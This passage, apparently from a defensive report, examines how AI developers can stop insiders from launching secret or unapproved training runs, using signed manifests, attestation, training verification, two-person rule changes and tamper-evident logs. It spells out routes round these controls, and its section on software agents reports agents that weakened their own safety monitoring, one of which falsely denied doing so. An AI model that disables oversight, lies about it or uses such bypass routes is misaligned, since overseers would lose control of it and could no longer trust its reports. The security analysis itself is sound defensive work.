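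The approvers' own software could also be compromised. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a company could let no more than two approvers use the same review program, so that tampering with one program could produce at most two bad signatures. That would require three separately built programs, which only a large developer is likely to pay for. A cheaper precaution, which Rivas and colleagues suggest for wallets, is a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies even when all the signatures are valid. For training, it could reject a manifest that exceeds the team's usual limits until someone has telephoned the approvers.

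Rivas and colleagues also criticise Bybit for using a wallet that could do far more than the company needed. A simpler wallet that could only transfer funds would have produced readable requests and could not have run a stranger's code. A training program that downloads and runs more code after launch creates the same danger, because the approvers' signatures cover only the program they reviewed. The manifest should list everything the job may load, and the cluster should block anything else.

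## Matching the approved manifest to the code and data that run: Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

The job manifest that approvers sign is only a description of the job. Even if every hash in the job request matches the manifest, the packaged program may not have come from the code the approvers read, and the machines may not load the approved data. An insider could show the approvers harmless source code and package a slightly different version, or leave the program alone and replace a data file after launch.

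Google has built a system that solves much of the code problem, but for its online services rather than training runs. Its clusters run on Borg, an internal scheduler that inspired Kubernetes. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week. Google (2019) said its check on these launches, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), reduces insider risk.

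### From reviewed code to a running job

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how code reaches production:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it before it enters the company's main code repository.
2. A build service turns the source code into a program. It works in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and signs a record of the source code, the build settings and the program's hash.
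3. Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the job meets the policy for that service.
4. If it does, the controller starts the job and gives it a certificate. The job needs this certificate to prove its identity to other services, including those that hold user data.

By default, the policy also requires review of any settings supplied at launch, such as command-line arguments. Without that rule, an engineer could run a reviewed program with unreviewed settings. Changing a policy counts as a code change, so a second person must review that too.

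The certificate helps BAB provide some protection even when people bypass the scheduler. A program started directly on a machine would not receive a certificate, so other services should refuse its requests. However, an administrator of that machine could presumably steal one from another job.

BAB also rechecks jobs at least once a day while they run, because a policy may have changed since launch. If a running job violates its policy, BAB alerts the service's owners and leaves them to deal with it. That works when an honest team is running an outdated program, but not when the dishonest employee is one of the owners.

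### Insiders, emergencies and the exception for machine learning

Google says BAB is meant to stop any employee acting alone from accessing user data without authorisation. It also hinders an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. Two employees working together could still approve each other's changes, and Google admits that it often lacks equivalent review for changes that outside developers make to open-source code. Google does not report how many insider attempts BAB has stopped, so the case for it rests mainly on its design.

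In an emergency, a Google engineer can override the block with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of its code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The override also works when BAB has broken down. Google needs the override because an outage of Search or Maps affects huge numbers of people within minutes. Training runs can usually wait, and a small fine-tuning job could finish before anyone read the notification. An AI company would therefore do better to require a second person to agree before an override.

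The biggest obstacle to copying BAB is that Google exempts some of the work that matters here. Google says that "iterative development of machine learning code" does not suit human review before launch, and that it uses alternative controls, which it does not describe. The exemption is understandable, since a researcher may change an experiment 20 times in a day. But a team rarely launches a six-week run on 4,000 GPUs, and it has time for a review when it does. A developer could apply a BAB-style rule only to large runs and to jobs that load its most capable models.

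It could also learn from how Google introduced the check. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google began by only recording violations, and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually turns on blocking almost immediately for new projects.

### Checking the program and its settings

Applied to training, this means the job request should name the packaged program by its digest, a hash of its contents. Engineers often use a tag such as `train:latest` instead, but anyone allowed to upload packages can usually move the tag to a different package. An admission rule can reject requests that use tags.

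The digest identifies the package but doesn't show which source code went into it. For that, the cluster needs a signed build record like Google's. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for such records that includes key ideas from BAB. The records typically use in-toto, a standard format for signed statements about how someone produced a piece of software. According to the glossary entry *SLSA*, they list the source repository and exact version, the build platform and the build settings. A simplified record for the 4,000-GPU run might look like this:

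```yaml
program: sha256:9c41...e07b
source: training-code, version 4f2d...81aa
built_by: central-build-service
settings: release
signature: (made with the build service's key)
```

The program's hash matches the `code` field in the signed manifest, and the source version tells the approvers which code to read.

SLSA's *Build* defines levels of protection. Level 1 requires only that a build record exists, so a dishonest researcher could write a false one. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build. A company worried about its own staff should aim for level 3 and combine it with mandatory code review, since a build record can be accurate even when the code is malicious. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification has a separate set of levels for source code.

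The command line and environment variables can often override the configuration file, so the manifest's `config` hash should cover all three. Otherwise, an insider could leave the approved file untouched and set a variable that points the program to a different dataset.

### Hashing a dataset

The usual tool for data is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Software hashes every file, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. The approvers sign only the root.

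A hash tree is better than a single hash of the whole dataset because a machine can check one file without reading the rest. It needs only one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, which is 20 hashes for a dataset of about a million files.

Hashing the training data takes a modest amount of computation. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about 62 terabytes at four bytes each. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, 64 cores could hash the whole dataset in about 16 minutes, provided the disks can read the data that fast.

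A bigger difficulty is that an insider could replace the data files after the cluster checks them at launch but before the program reads them, which might be three weeks later. Each machine therefore has to check the files when it reads them.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. If the dataset fits into protected memory, the prototype hashes it once while loading it. Otherwise it hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, using arithmetic designed to make forgery impractical. Training programs usually read records in random order, but the product is the same in any order. The prototype includes each record's position in the dataset when hashing it, so swapping two records in the dataset changes the result.

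The second method can be slow. Calculating statistics over BookCorpus, a collection of novels, took 577 minutes with it and 332 without. Hashing the same collection in memory took about three seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the overhead is under 11% for common operations because the model's own calculations take most of the time. They tested training on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and fine-tuning on models with up to 8 billion.

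### What can change after a matching start

A job that starts with exactly the approved files can still run code later that the manifest doesn't list. Blocking connections to the internet and to unapproved storage prevents most downloads of such code. Saved weights also need checking, because files in Python's common "pickle" format can run code when a program opens them.

Interactive sessions are harder to forbid. In Kubernetes, the command `kubectl exec` lets an engineer run commands inside a container that is already running. Someone could use it to edit a setting or copy in new data, and the launch records would still match the approved manifest. An admission rule can block these sessions, but engineers will sometimes need one urgently to keep a 4,000-GPU run going. The company could allow them only if a second engineer watches and the cluster records every command.

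Each restart is an opportunity to change the job, because after a crash the program typically rereads its settings and loads the latest saved weights. The cluster should repeat its checks each time. It should also verify that the weights came from the same run, since an insider might have replaced them with an altered copy. The training system could sign a hash of each set of weights when saving it, together with the hash of the previous set, and the cluster could accept only the latest set at the next restart.

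Some training data, such as the attempts a model generates during RL, doesn't exist at launch, so nobody can hash it in advance. The approvers can sign the hashes of the starting model, the tasks and the grading program, which together largely determine what the model learns. The cluster can then hash the attempts in batches as the model generates them. These hashes give investigators a reliable record, but they don't let approvers inspect the data before the model learns from it.

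### Attestation with confidential GPUs

All these checks run on software that an administrator of the machine could alter. Attestation helps because the hardware itself reports what the machine has loaded. Intel and NVIDIA sell it as part of confidential computing, mainly to customers who don't want a cloud provider to see their data.

The processor and the GPU produce separate evidence. When a virtual machine starts, an Intel processor measures the machine's software image, and Intel software on the same computer signs the result. The GPU's report includes its driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists checks that these measurements match the company's reference values and that the report contains a random number chosen for that request, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.

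Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, which checks it. Intel then returns a single signed result (Intel, 2026). NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* adds that customers can run their own verifier, although the version Intel supports still gets its reference values from NVIDIA.

If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no result, so a launch check that required one would block the job. The check would also depend on two outside companies. Each request covers at most eight GPUs, so the 4,000-GPU run would need at least 500 requests.

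The standard GPU report covers NVIDIA's own software but not the training program or data. The processor's measurement covers the program only if the virtual machine's image includes it. Chantasantitam and colleagues added hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the finished model to the processor's report before the hardware signed it, so a verifier can confirm which inputs produced the model.

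A developer could use such reports much as Google uses BAB's certificates, by storing its best models encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine whose report matches a signed manifest. This would be especially useful against secret fine-tuning, which requires the original model's weights. The design is a proposal that combines existing parts, and it would not stop an insider from training a new model from scratch.

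### The cost and limits of GPU attestation

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slowed training on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Training in 16-bit numbers took 11% to 13% longer, and training in 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, but they had to encrypt the data they sent one another.

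A 13% slowdown would add about five and a half days to a six-week run. A run on 500 machines would probably slow down more, because confidential mode disables the usual direct transfer of data between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to pass through each machine's processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown. They expect a newer standard for connecting devices to make the extra step unnecessary once hardware supports it.

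NVIDIA's H100 left its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that attestation on Blackwell does not yet cover the software that manages those links, or that software's settings.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. SecurityWeek reports on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted secret keys by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected job appear protected. Intel (2025) responded that it still treats such physical attacks as outside what its technology defends against. Attestation therefore protects much better against a researcher with a remote login than against a technician who can open the machines. A developer that relies on it still needs locks,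 cameras and a rule that nobody works on the hardware alone.

### Checking a training run afterwards

Another line of research tries to establish what happened in a training run from the records it leaves. It began in 2021 with proof-of-learning, a method for settling who owns a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights. Random variation in the hardware prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts small differences.

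Researchers soon found ways to fake these records. Two verification frameworks, *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (2026), cite a paper called "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think". Proof-of-learning was also designed only to defeat cheats who use less compute than the original run, and a company investigating its own staff can't safely assume that limit.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The trainer has to show which data produced the model, even if a cheat can spend a great deal of compute. One way to cheat is to work backwards, by constructing a false dataset or a convenient starting point that leads to the same final weights. To prevent this, they derive a number called the seed from the data:

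*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the pieces of data, and *r* is a number the trainer may choose, which lets them use the same data for several experiments. The seed determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data changes both completely, so someone trying to cheat can't plan the result of the training.

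Their second tool relies on the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well for a while after training on it. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the model was supposedly just trained on. With a 1% sample, these tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining.

Choi and colleagues tried several attacks, mostly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens:

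| What the cheat does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints don't remember their data |
| Skips some of the declared data | The memory test raises suspicion and retraining can confirm it |
| Adds a lot of secret data | Retraining the affected interval |
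| Adds a little secret data in a few places | Nothing reliable |

The case in the last row matters most for secret loyalties. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger. It also doesn't work for RL, where the data is unknown in advance. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still found only limited experimental tests of such methods, and noted that the attacks studied involved dishonest data, starting weights or checkpoints, but not dishonest training code.

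The method is more practical for a developer's security team than for an outside regulator, because it requires access to confidential data and similar hardware, which the security team could already have.

Newer work detects small additions better. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to the model during training. Each entry contains hashes of the batch of data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The system then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check whether the declared data and code produce the recorded result. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took up to 19% longer with the system than without it. The system detected secretly added data almost every time at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a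 model.

They spread the secret data evenly over the run, which suits random checks. If the system checks each update independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all *k* altered updates is 0.99^*k*. An insider who altered 500 updates would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one who altered only ten would escape about 90% of the time. Ten might not be enough to instil a hidden loyalty, though, and the company could pay for more frequent checks.

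Liu and Sharma also assume that a cheat cannot forge or modify the scrambled program that signs the record, even though it runs alongside the training. This is a strong assumption if the cheat is an insider who administers the machines. A mathematical proof of each update would avoid the assumption, but they consider current methods too slow. One method takes nearly a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times larger.

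### FlexHEG: chips that would require a licence

Even with the checks described so far, the accelerators will run anything that reaches them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that can itself refuse to run a workload. In this design, called FlexHEG, a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor through which all the chip's data and instructions pass. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

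As far as these proposals show, nobody has built a complete FlexHEG device. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the devices "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers simpler versions, including changing existing chips' firmware and using a server's network card as the guarantee processor.

The guarantee processor could block a large computation that lacks a cryptographic licence. Petrie and colleagues mention licensing a developer that has passed an audit, or approving one specific run with signatures from several authorities. Approving a specific run this way would amount to a quorum-signed manifest that the chip itself checks. Logging in to the machine directly would not bypass the chip's check, so this design would come closer than any scheduler to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check is always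 invoked.

Licences would expire, and withdrawing permission would mean not renewing one. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to stop a chip remotely, because its owner could block any stop command.

FlexHEG would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much compute went into it, to catch large runs divided among many chips. Each device would add its own compute to the total, which would stay with the weights as they moved between chips, so even a small fine-tuning job on a frontier model could need a licence. Receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge some unsolved problems, such as compute disguised as training data.

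They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. A chip might confirm that a run used the approved data and stayed within its limit, but it could not determine the intended use of the finished model.

Petrie and colleagues designed FlexHEG mainly for agreements between countries, but who may set the rules matters just as much within a company. If the chip's owner controls the rules, a chief executive could order staff to issue a licence for a secret run. If an outside body holds some of the keys, the executive would need its agreement, but that body could then shut down the company's training by refusing to sign.

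## Who can change the scheduler and its rules

A launch-time check is currently software, and some of the people who maintain the cluster can change it. Chips that require their own licence would be hard for staff to override, but nobody can buy them yet. No company can fully achieve the tamper-proof mechanism Anderson wanted, because somebody has to install updates and repair faults. A company can still limit what one person can change alone and make sure that other people find out about any changes.

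### Seven roles with power over the check

Cluster administrators are the obvious group. They install the scheduler, set the quotas, and add or remove admission rules.

Many companies keep those rules as text files in a shared repository, and a program copies the latest version to the cluster. Anyone who can get an edit into the repository can change a rule without a cluster login.

A less obvious way to get around admission rules is to change the control plane's database directly, because the rules apply only to requests sent to the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, access to the database is equivalent to full administrator rights. Administrators of individual machines have less power, because they can misuse only the chips in machines they can log in to.

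The identity system determines which person a login belongs to and which groups that person is in. In describing its research infrastructure, OpenAI says that it builds this on Microsoft's Azure Entra ID and that the service helps it detect unusual logins. An administrator of such a system might be able to make a friend an approver or take over an approver's login.

Owners of the company's cloud account can create a second cluster with no approval check. People with physical access to the machines can replace disks, firmware or whole computers.

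| Role | What they could change | Trace it leaves | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | Rules, quotas and queue settings | Entries in the control plane's audit log | Temporary rights that a second person grants |
| Editor of the policy repository | The text of a rule, such as its GPU threshold | The edit history, with author and reviewer | Review by a separate policy team |
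| Holder of the control plane's database | Stored jobs, rules and approvals | Often nothing in the audit log, but a mismatch with backups | Very few accounts, and approvals with digital signatures |
| Administrator of a machine | What runs on that machine's chips | Busy chips with no matching job | Comparison of chip activity with job records |
| Identity-system administrator | Who counts as an approver or administrator | A record of changes to accounts and groups | Approvers' hardware keys, registered elsewhere |
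| Cloud account owner | Machines, networks and entire clusters | The provider's activity log and bills | Limits that only the provider can lift |
| Person with physical access | Disks, firmware and cabling | Door records, camera footage and machine outages | Locks, and a rule against working alone |

Some products add their own exemptions, such as the one for root in Slurm's sample script or the one for the management account in AWS. One person may also hold several roles. At a small company, the engineer who built the cluster may hold five.

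For each row, the company should work out the smallest number of people who could together start an unapproved run. If one person is enough in any row, the company's 3-of-5 rule doesn't bind that person.

The count should include junior staff. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, and said its commercial models were unaffected. A list based on job titles would probably omit an intern, so the count should be based on the permissions people hold.

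### Temporary rights

The simplest safeguard is to give nobody permanent administrator rights. An engineer who needs them requests them, states a reason, and has them for only an hour or two.

Suppose 40 engineers have permanent rights to change the scheduler's rules. A stolen login could then change the rules during 6,720 person-hours a week (40 engineers × 168 hours). If engineers instead have the rights only when they need them, and each needs them for two hours a week, that falls to 80 person-hours, a reduction of nearly 99%. This protects well against stolen logins but much less against a dishonest engineer, who can wait for a real fault and ask for the rights to repair it.

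Temporary rights also help investigators find out who weakened a rule, because only the few people who held those rights at the time could have done it.

### Two people for every rule change

The company needs a second person's approval to guard against a dishonest engineer. Google calls this multi-party authorisation. The system holds an engineer's sensitive command and runs it only after a colleague with suitable authority approves it. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, points out that the second person catches honest mistakes as well as malice.

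Requiring a second person's approval is weaker if everyone uses the same type of centrally managed computer, because an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the approver's too. For especially sensitive actions, Google's remedy is a further approval from a separately secured phone. Something similar might have protected Bybit's signers, since they all relied on one web page.

Two-person approval should cover changes to the rule's text, the list of approvers, the exemptions, and the setting that decides whether the check fails open, because an insider could use any of them to bypass the approval requirement. In Control Room's case, it should also cover changes to how long the engines may reuse an old authorisation.

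A second approver can still miss changes that look harmless one at a time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes how safeguards could weaken this way over months, as exceptions pile up and people remove alerts that never seem to catch anything. Each change is reasonable at the time, but nobody reviews their combined effect.

Suppose researchers persuade the company to raise the 512-GPU limit, above which jobs need approval, by a quarter each time it buys more machines. The limit would reach about 3,800 GPUs after nine increases and 4,800 after ten. The 4,000-GPU run would then need no approval, although no reviewer ever agreed to exempt it. The company could avoid this by showing reviewers the original limit beside the proposed one, and by having somebody reapprove the whole set of rules every six months.

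The explanation attached to a change causes another problem. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the author's explanation first will tend to check whether the change matches it instead of judging the change independently, even if the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time. They reasoned from public documents and did not observe any reviewers, but the effect is plausible enough to design for. The company could run last month's job requests through both the old and new rules and show the reviewer every job that would get a different answer. That list doesn't depend on the author's explanation, but it would miss a loophole for a kind of job that nobody submitted last month.

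### A separate owner for the rules

The team that runs the scheduler is a poor choice to own the approval rule, because managers usually judge that team on how busy it keeps expensive chips, and an approval rule leaves some of them idle. A separate policy team could write the rule and review changes to it, while the scheduler team keeps the cluster running but can't edit the rule.

On a standard Kubernetes cluster, that separation takes some work because a full administrator can edit everything. The company would have to give the scheduler team a narrower role and protect the rule with policies stored outside the API. It would also have to decide who may update the policy engine, since a faulty or malicious update can stop the engine from enforcing even a well-written rule.

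Developers' public documents suggest that this ownership is often vague. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the controls of a typical frontier developer from material by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws in California and the EU. Their model has 15 controllers, meaning people or systems that can act on something else, and 21 relationships between controllers and what they control. For each relationship, they asked who acts, on what, and how the controller learns the result.

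Four enforcement mechanisms were well documented:

- access controls
- lists of commands that AI agents may run
- automated tests of security-relevant code
- sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach

The public record did not identify who writes the policy that the mechanism enforces for any of the four. Developers may well have policy owners and not mention them, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But outsiders cannot check whether the owner of an approval rule is independent if they don't know who the owner is.

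### Emergencies

Sooner or later the approval system will break while an important job is waiting. Break-glass access lets somebody override the system. Adkins and colleagues recommend restricting this access to the small team that keeps the service running, sometimes only from particular locations, and monitoring every use closely. They also recommend testing it regularly, because an override that nobody has tried in a year may not work.

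Unlike an outage at Google, a training job that cannot start can wait for a second person to agree. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 4,000 idle GPUs cost $8,000 an hour, so waking that person is nearly always worth it. The alert should go to people outside the requesting team, and the cluster should stop the job after a few hours unless the usual approvers have approved it.

Many more people should be able to stop a job than to change the scheduler's rules. Stopping a run by mistake wastes some money, but waiting for a second signature might leave a dangerous run going. Public documents tend to assign the power to approve more clearly than the power to stop. Carlucci and colleagues found an official who could authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named person with the power to restrict or pause its use afterwards. OpenAI's September guidelines at least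 propose making a senior leader accountable for each run's incident response.

Letting many people stop training jobs makes sabotage easier. The company can limit the damage by saving the model's weights frequently and requiring a name and a reason for each stop.

### Logs that administrators cannot edit

All these safeguards depend on a reliable record of who did what. If administrators can edit the log, a dishonest one can change a rule and then remove the evidence.

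The cluster should therefore send each entry straight to storage that its own administrators cannot change. The entries can also form a chain, in which each one includes a hash of everything before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is a hash function, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. Altering an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an auditor. A log rewritten after that would not match the auditor's copy of the hash.

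Checking the chain cannot reveal entries that were never added to it. An insider might stop the cluster from sending entries for an hour, so the storage system should raise an alarm if it receives no message for about a minute. Bills and chip temperatures provide a further check, because a training run uses power and money even if it is not logged.

### Who guards the approval system?

Suppose the company now requires two people to approve any change to the rules. The program that records their approvals has administrators, who could insert a false approval or quietly appoint a new approver. The company could protect that program with another two-person system, but somebody would administer that system as well. Each layer makes the attack harder. As long as employees run the top layer, though, some small group of them can change everything below it.

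Outside keyholders can end the regress. The checking program would accept a new rule or list of approvers only if, say, two of three people outside the company signed it. Sigstore's root keyholders sign changes to its list of keys in much the same way. Administrators could still edit the files but could not produce the signatures.

They might replace the checking program instead. Tying the key for the company's encrypted models to attestation, as with signed manifests, would keep those models from any machine without the approved checker. Somebody administers the service that releases keys, so changes to its settings should need the outside signatures too. The list of things that need an outside signature must stay short, or the keyholders will get so many routine updates to approve that they stop reading them. Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small, helps here too, because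 a small mechanism changes less often.

A separate log is cheaper, and it ends the regress by detecting unapproved changes. Every hour, the cluster would send an outside auditor hashes of its rules, list of approvers and checking program. If a hash changed without a matching approval, the auditor would ask why. The hashes reveal nothing confidential. The auditor needs no rights on the cluster, and the cluster's administrators need none on the auditor's log, so neither side can both make a change and hide it.

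The log won't stop a fine-tuning job that finishes within the hour. The auditor also has to know that the hashes match the software actually running, which again requires attestation or occasional surprise inspections. Outside keyholders are better protection for the most capable models, where one small job could do lasting harm. For the rest of a busy research cluster, the log is probably enough.

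### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights. It also says that OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual activity. An earlier OpenAI statement (2025) mentions strict access controls and penetration tests for training environments. Neither document commits OpenAI to requiring two people to approve a change to the rules for launching training jobs, although the framework says its list is incomplete.

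OpenAI is more precise about how the framework itself can be changed. Named officials, including the chief information security officer and the general counsel, may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. A developer could handle changes to its scheduler rules in much the same way, but with a shorter deadline, because an insider could finish a lot of training in 30 days.

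Such changelogs are useful because companies can weaken their commitments quietly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and it was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good private controls could still score badly.

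The limited range of threats that developers plan for is a bigger concern. Carlucci and colleagues describe a typical developer that designs its security to resist criminals and "unsophisticated insiders", a scope they took from Anthropic's risk reports. The developer does not claim to resist sophisticated insiders, and an administrator who understands the scheduler and has months to prepare would surely count as one.

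*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, offers a more demanding scale. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals making a modest effort. Level 3 adds insiders and criminal syndicates, and levels 4 and 5 cover increasingly determined attacks by the most capable states.

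RAND's scale concerns the theft of weights, so a company might reach level 3 by securing its weights and still let one administrator edit the scheduler. That administrator could allow a secret training run without stealing any weights. The levels would be a better guide here if a company also applied them to its rules, approver list and logs.

Regulators could ask about this. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models, according to Delaney and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people have each level of access, along with security violations and results from their insider-risk programmes. Because this information could help a malicious employee, developers would send it to regulators in a confidential annex. Carlucci and colleagues would add the number and age of exceptions to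 security rules to these reports, which would reveal a gradual loosening of the rules that a single inspection misses.

### Software agents as administrators

Programs now hold some administrator roles. Delaney and colleagues note that AI developers' internal models often have access to training infrastructure and security controls. According to Carlucci and colleagues' reconstruction, coding agents can read their own safeguards' code and could technically attempt to change it.

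In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports.

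Neither incident involved an approval check for training. But an agent that can remove a monitor during a routine task could presumably also loosen an admission rule, and the engineer who assigned the task might never find out. The false denial is also a reason to rely on the log instead of the agent's summary.

An agent often works under its user's login and so has all the user's rights. If each agent had its own identity, the company could deny it the right to change rules, approver lists and logs, even when its user has that right. An agent could still draft a change for two people to approve. Its own approval should not count as one of the two, and neither should a second agent's, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

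Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company may start using a new model with controls that still suit the old one. Rights that were safe for a model that could barely edit a configuration file may not be safe for its successor, so the company should let these rights expire at each upgrade and renew them only by a deliberate decision.

### When the chief executive gives the order

A chief executive without administrator rights can still order administrators to change the rule, and dismiss them if they refuse. Two-person approval offers much less protection in this case, because both approvers work for her.

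Requiring at least two employees to change the scheduler or its rules still has some value against an executive who wants a secretly loyal model. The employees become witnesses, and the change leaves a record. She has good reason to fear witnesses, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report certain safety concerns. But she may be able to choose two people who will keep quiet, or give them an innocent explanation.

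The problem is hard partly because chief executives are supposed to make such decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A scheduler cannot detect whether an executive is overruling overcautious advisers or hiding something.

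Members of the board committee would be natural keyholders because they don't report to the chief executive. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) profiles the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a model's release until the company addresses its safety concerns. That power is of little use if the chief executive never intends to release the model, so the committee would also need a say over changes to the rules for launching training jobs.

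A board's independence has limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A keyholder who expects a similar outcome may sign a change they object to. At least one keyholder should therefore be someone the company can't remove, such as an auditor whom only a regulator can replace.

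Executives will object that outsiders could hold up urgent work or use their veto to bargain over other matters. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the authority to tighten a rule immediately on its own, and giving the keyholders a week's notice only before loosening one. The chief executive would lose only the power to loosen a rule in secret, which she should rarely need. The change would take effect after the week unless enough keyholders objected, so it would go through if none of them responded. The keyholders could not start a training run or choose one.

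She could still tell staff to build another cluster without the check, or to take machines out of this one. Either would require engineers, technicians, electricity and time, each of which makes discovery more likely. This protection weakens as AI agents take over the engineers' work. An agent that had administrator rights and would not object could make the change alone, which is the strongest reason not to give agents any rights over the check.

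## Blocking at launch compared with accounting afterwards: misuse of research clusters

An insider who gets around the launch-time check still has to use chips, which draws power, produces activity records and adds to bills. Compute accounting can use these traces to reveal a job that no approver saw, but only after the job has started.

### Matching records from different systems

A company usually has several records of what its chips are doing, and different people control them:

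| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's job records | Each job's owner, project, chips, start and end | Programs started without the scheduler | Cluster administrators |
| Counters on the chips | Which chips are busy, and how busy | Who is using them and why | Administrators of the machines |
| Power readings | Electricity used by each rack of machines | Small jobs, and the purpose of any job | Staff who run the building |
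| Cloud bills | Rented machines and hours | The jobs on those machines | The provider |

Suppose a cluster has 500 machines with eight H100 GPUs each. The scheduler lists jobs on 436 of them, but the counters show activity on all 500. The other 64 machines have 512 GPUs running without a listed job. An insider who also falsified the counters would still have to hide or explain the power use, because 512 H100s draw about 360 kilowatts at full load.

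Some mismatches are harmless. Technicians test repaired machines by running them hard for a few hours, often without going through the scheduler. The company should require technicians to submit these tests as jobs, or the staff who investigate mismatches will learn to ignore them.

NVIDIA's standard tool reports utilisation as the share of time a GPU was running anything at all, so a trivial program can reach 100%. Estimating FLOP requires more detailed counters that measure how active the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits are.

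Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stricter form of accounting. A data centre registers what its chips do, lets a verifier check the register, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

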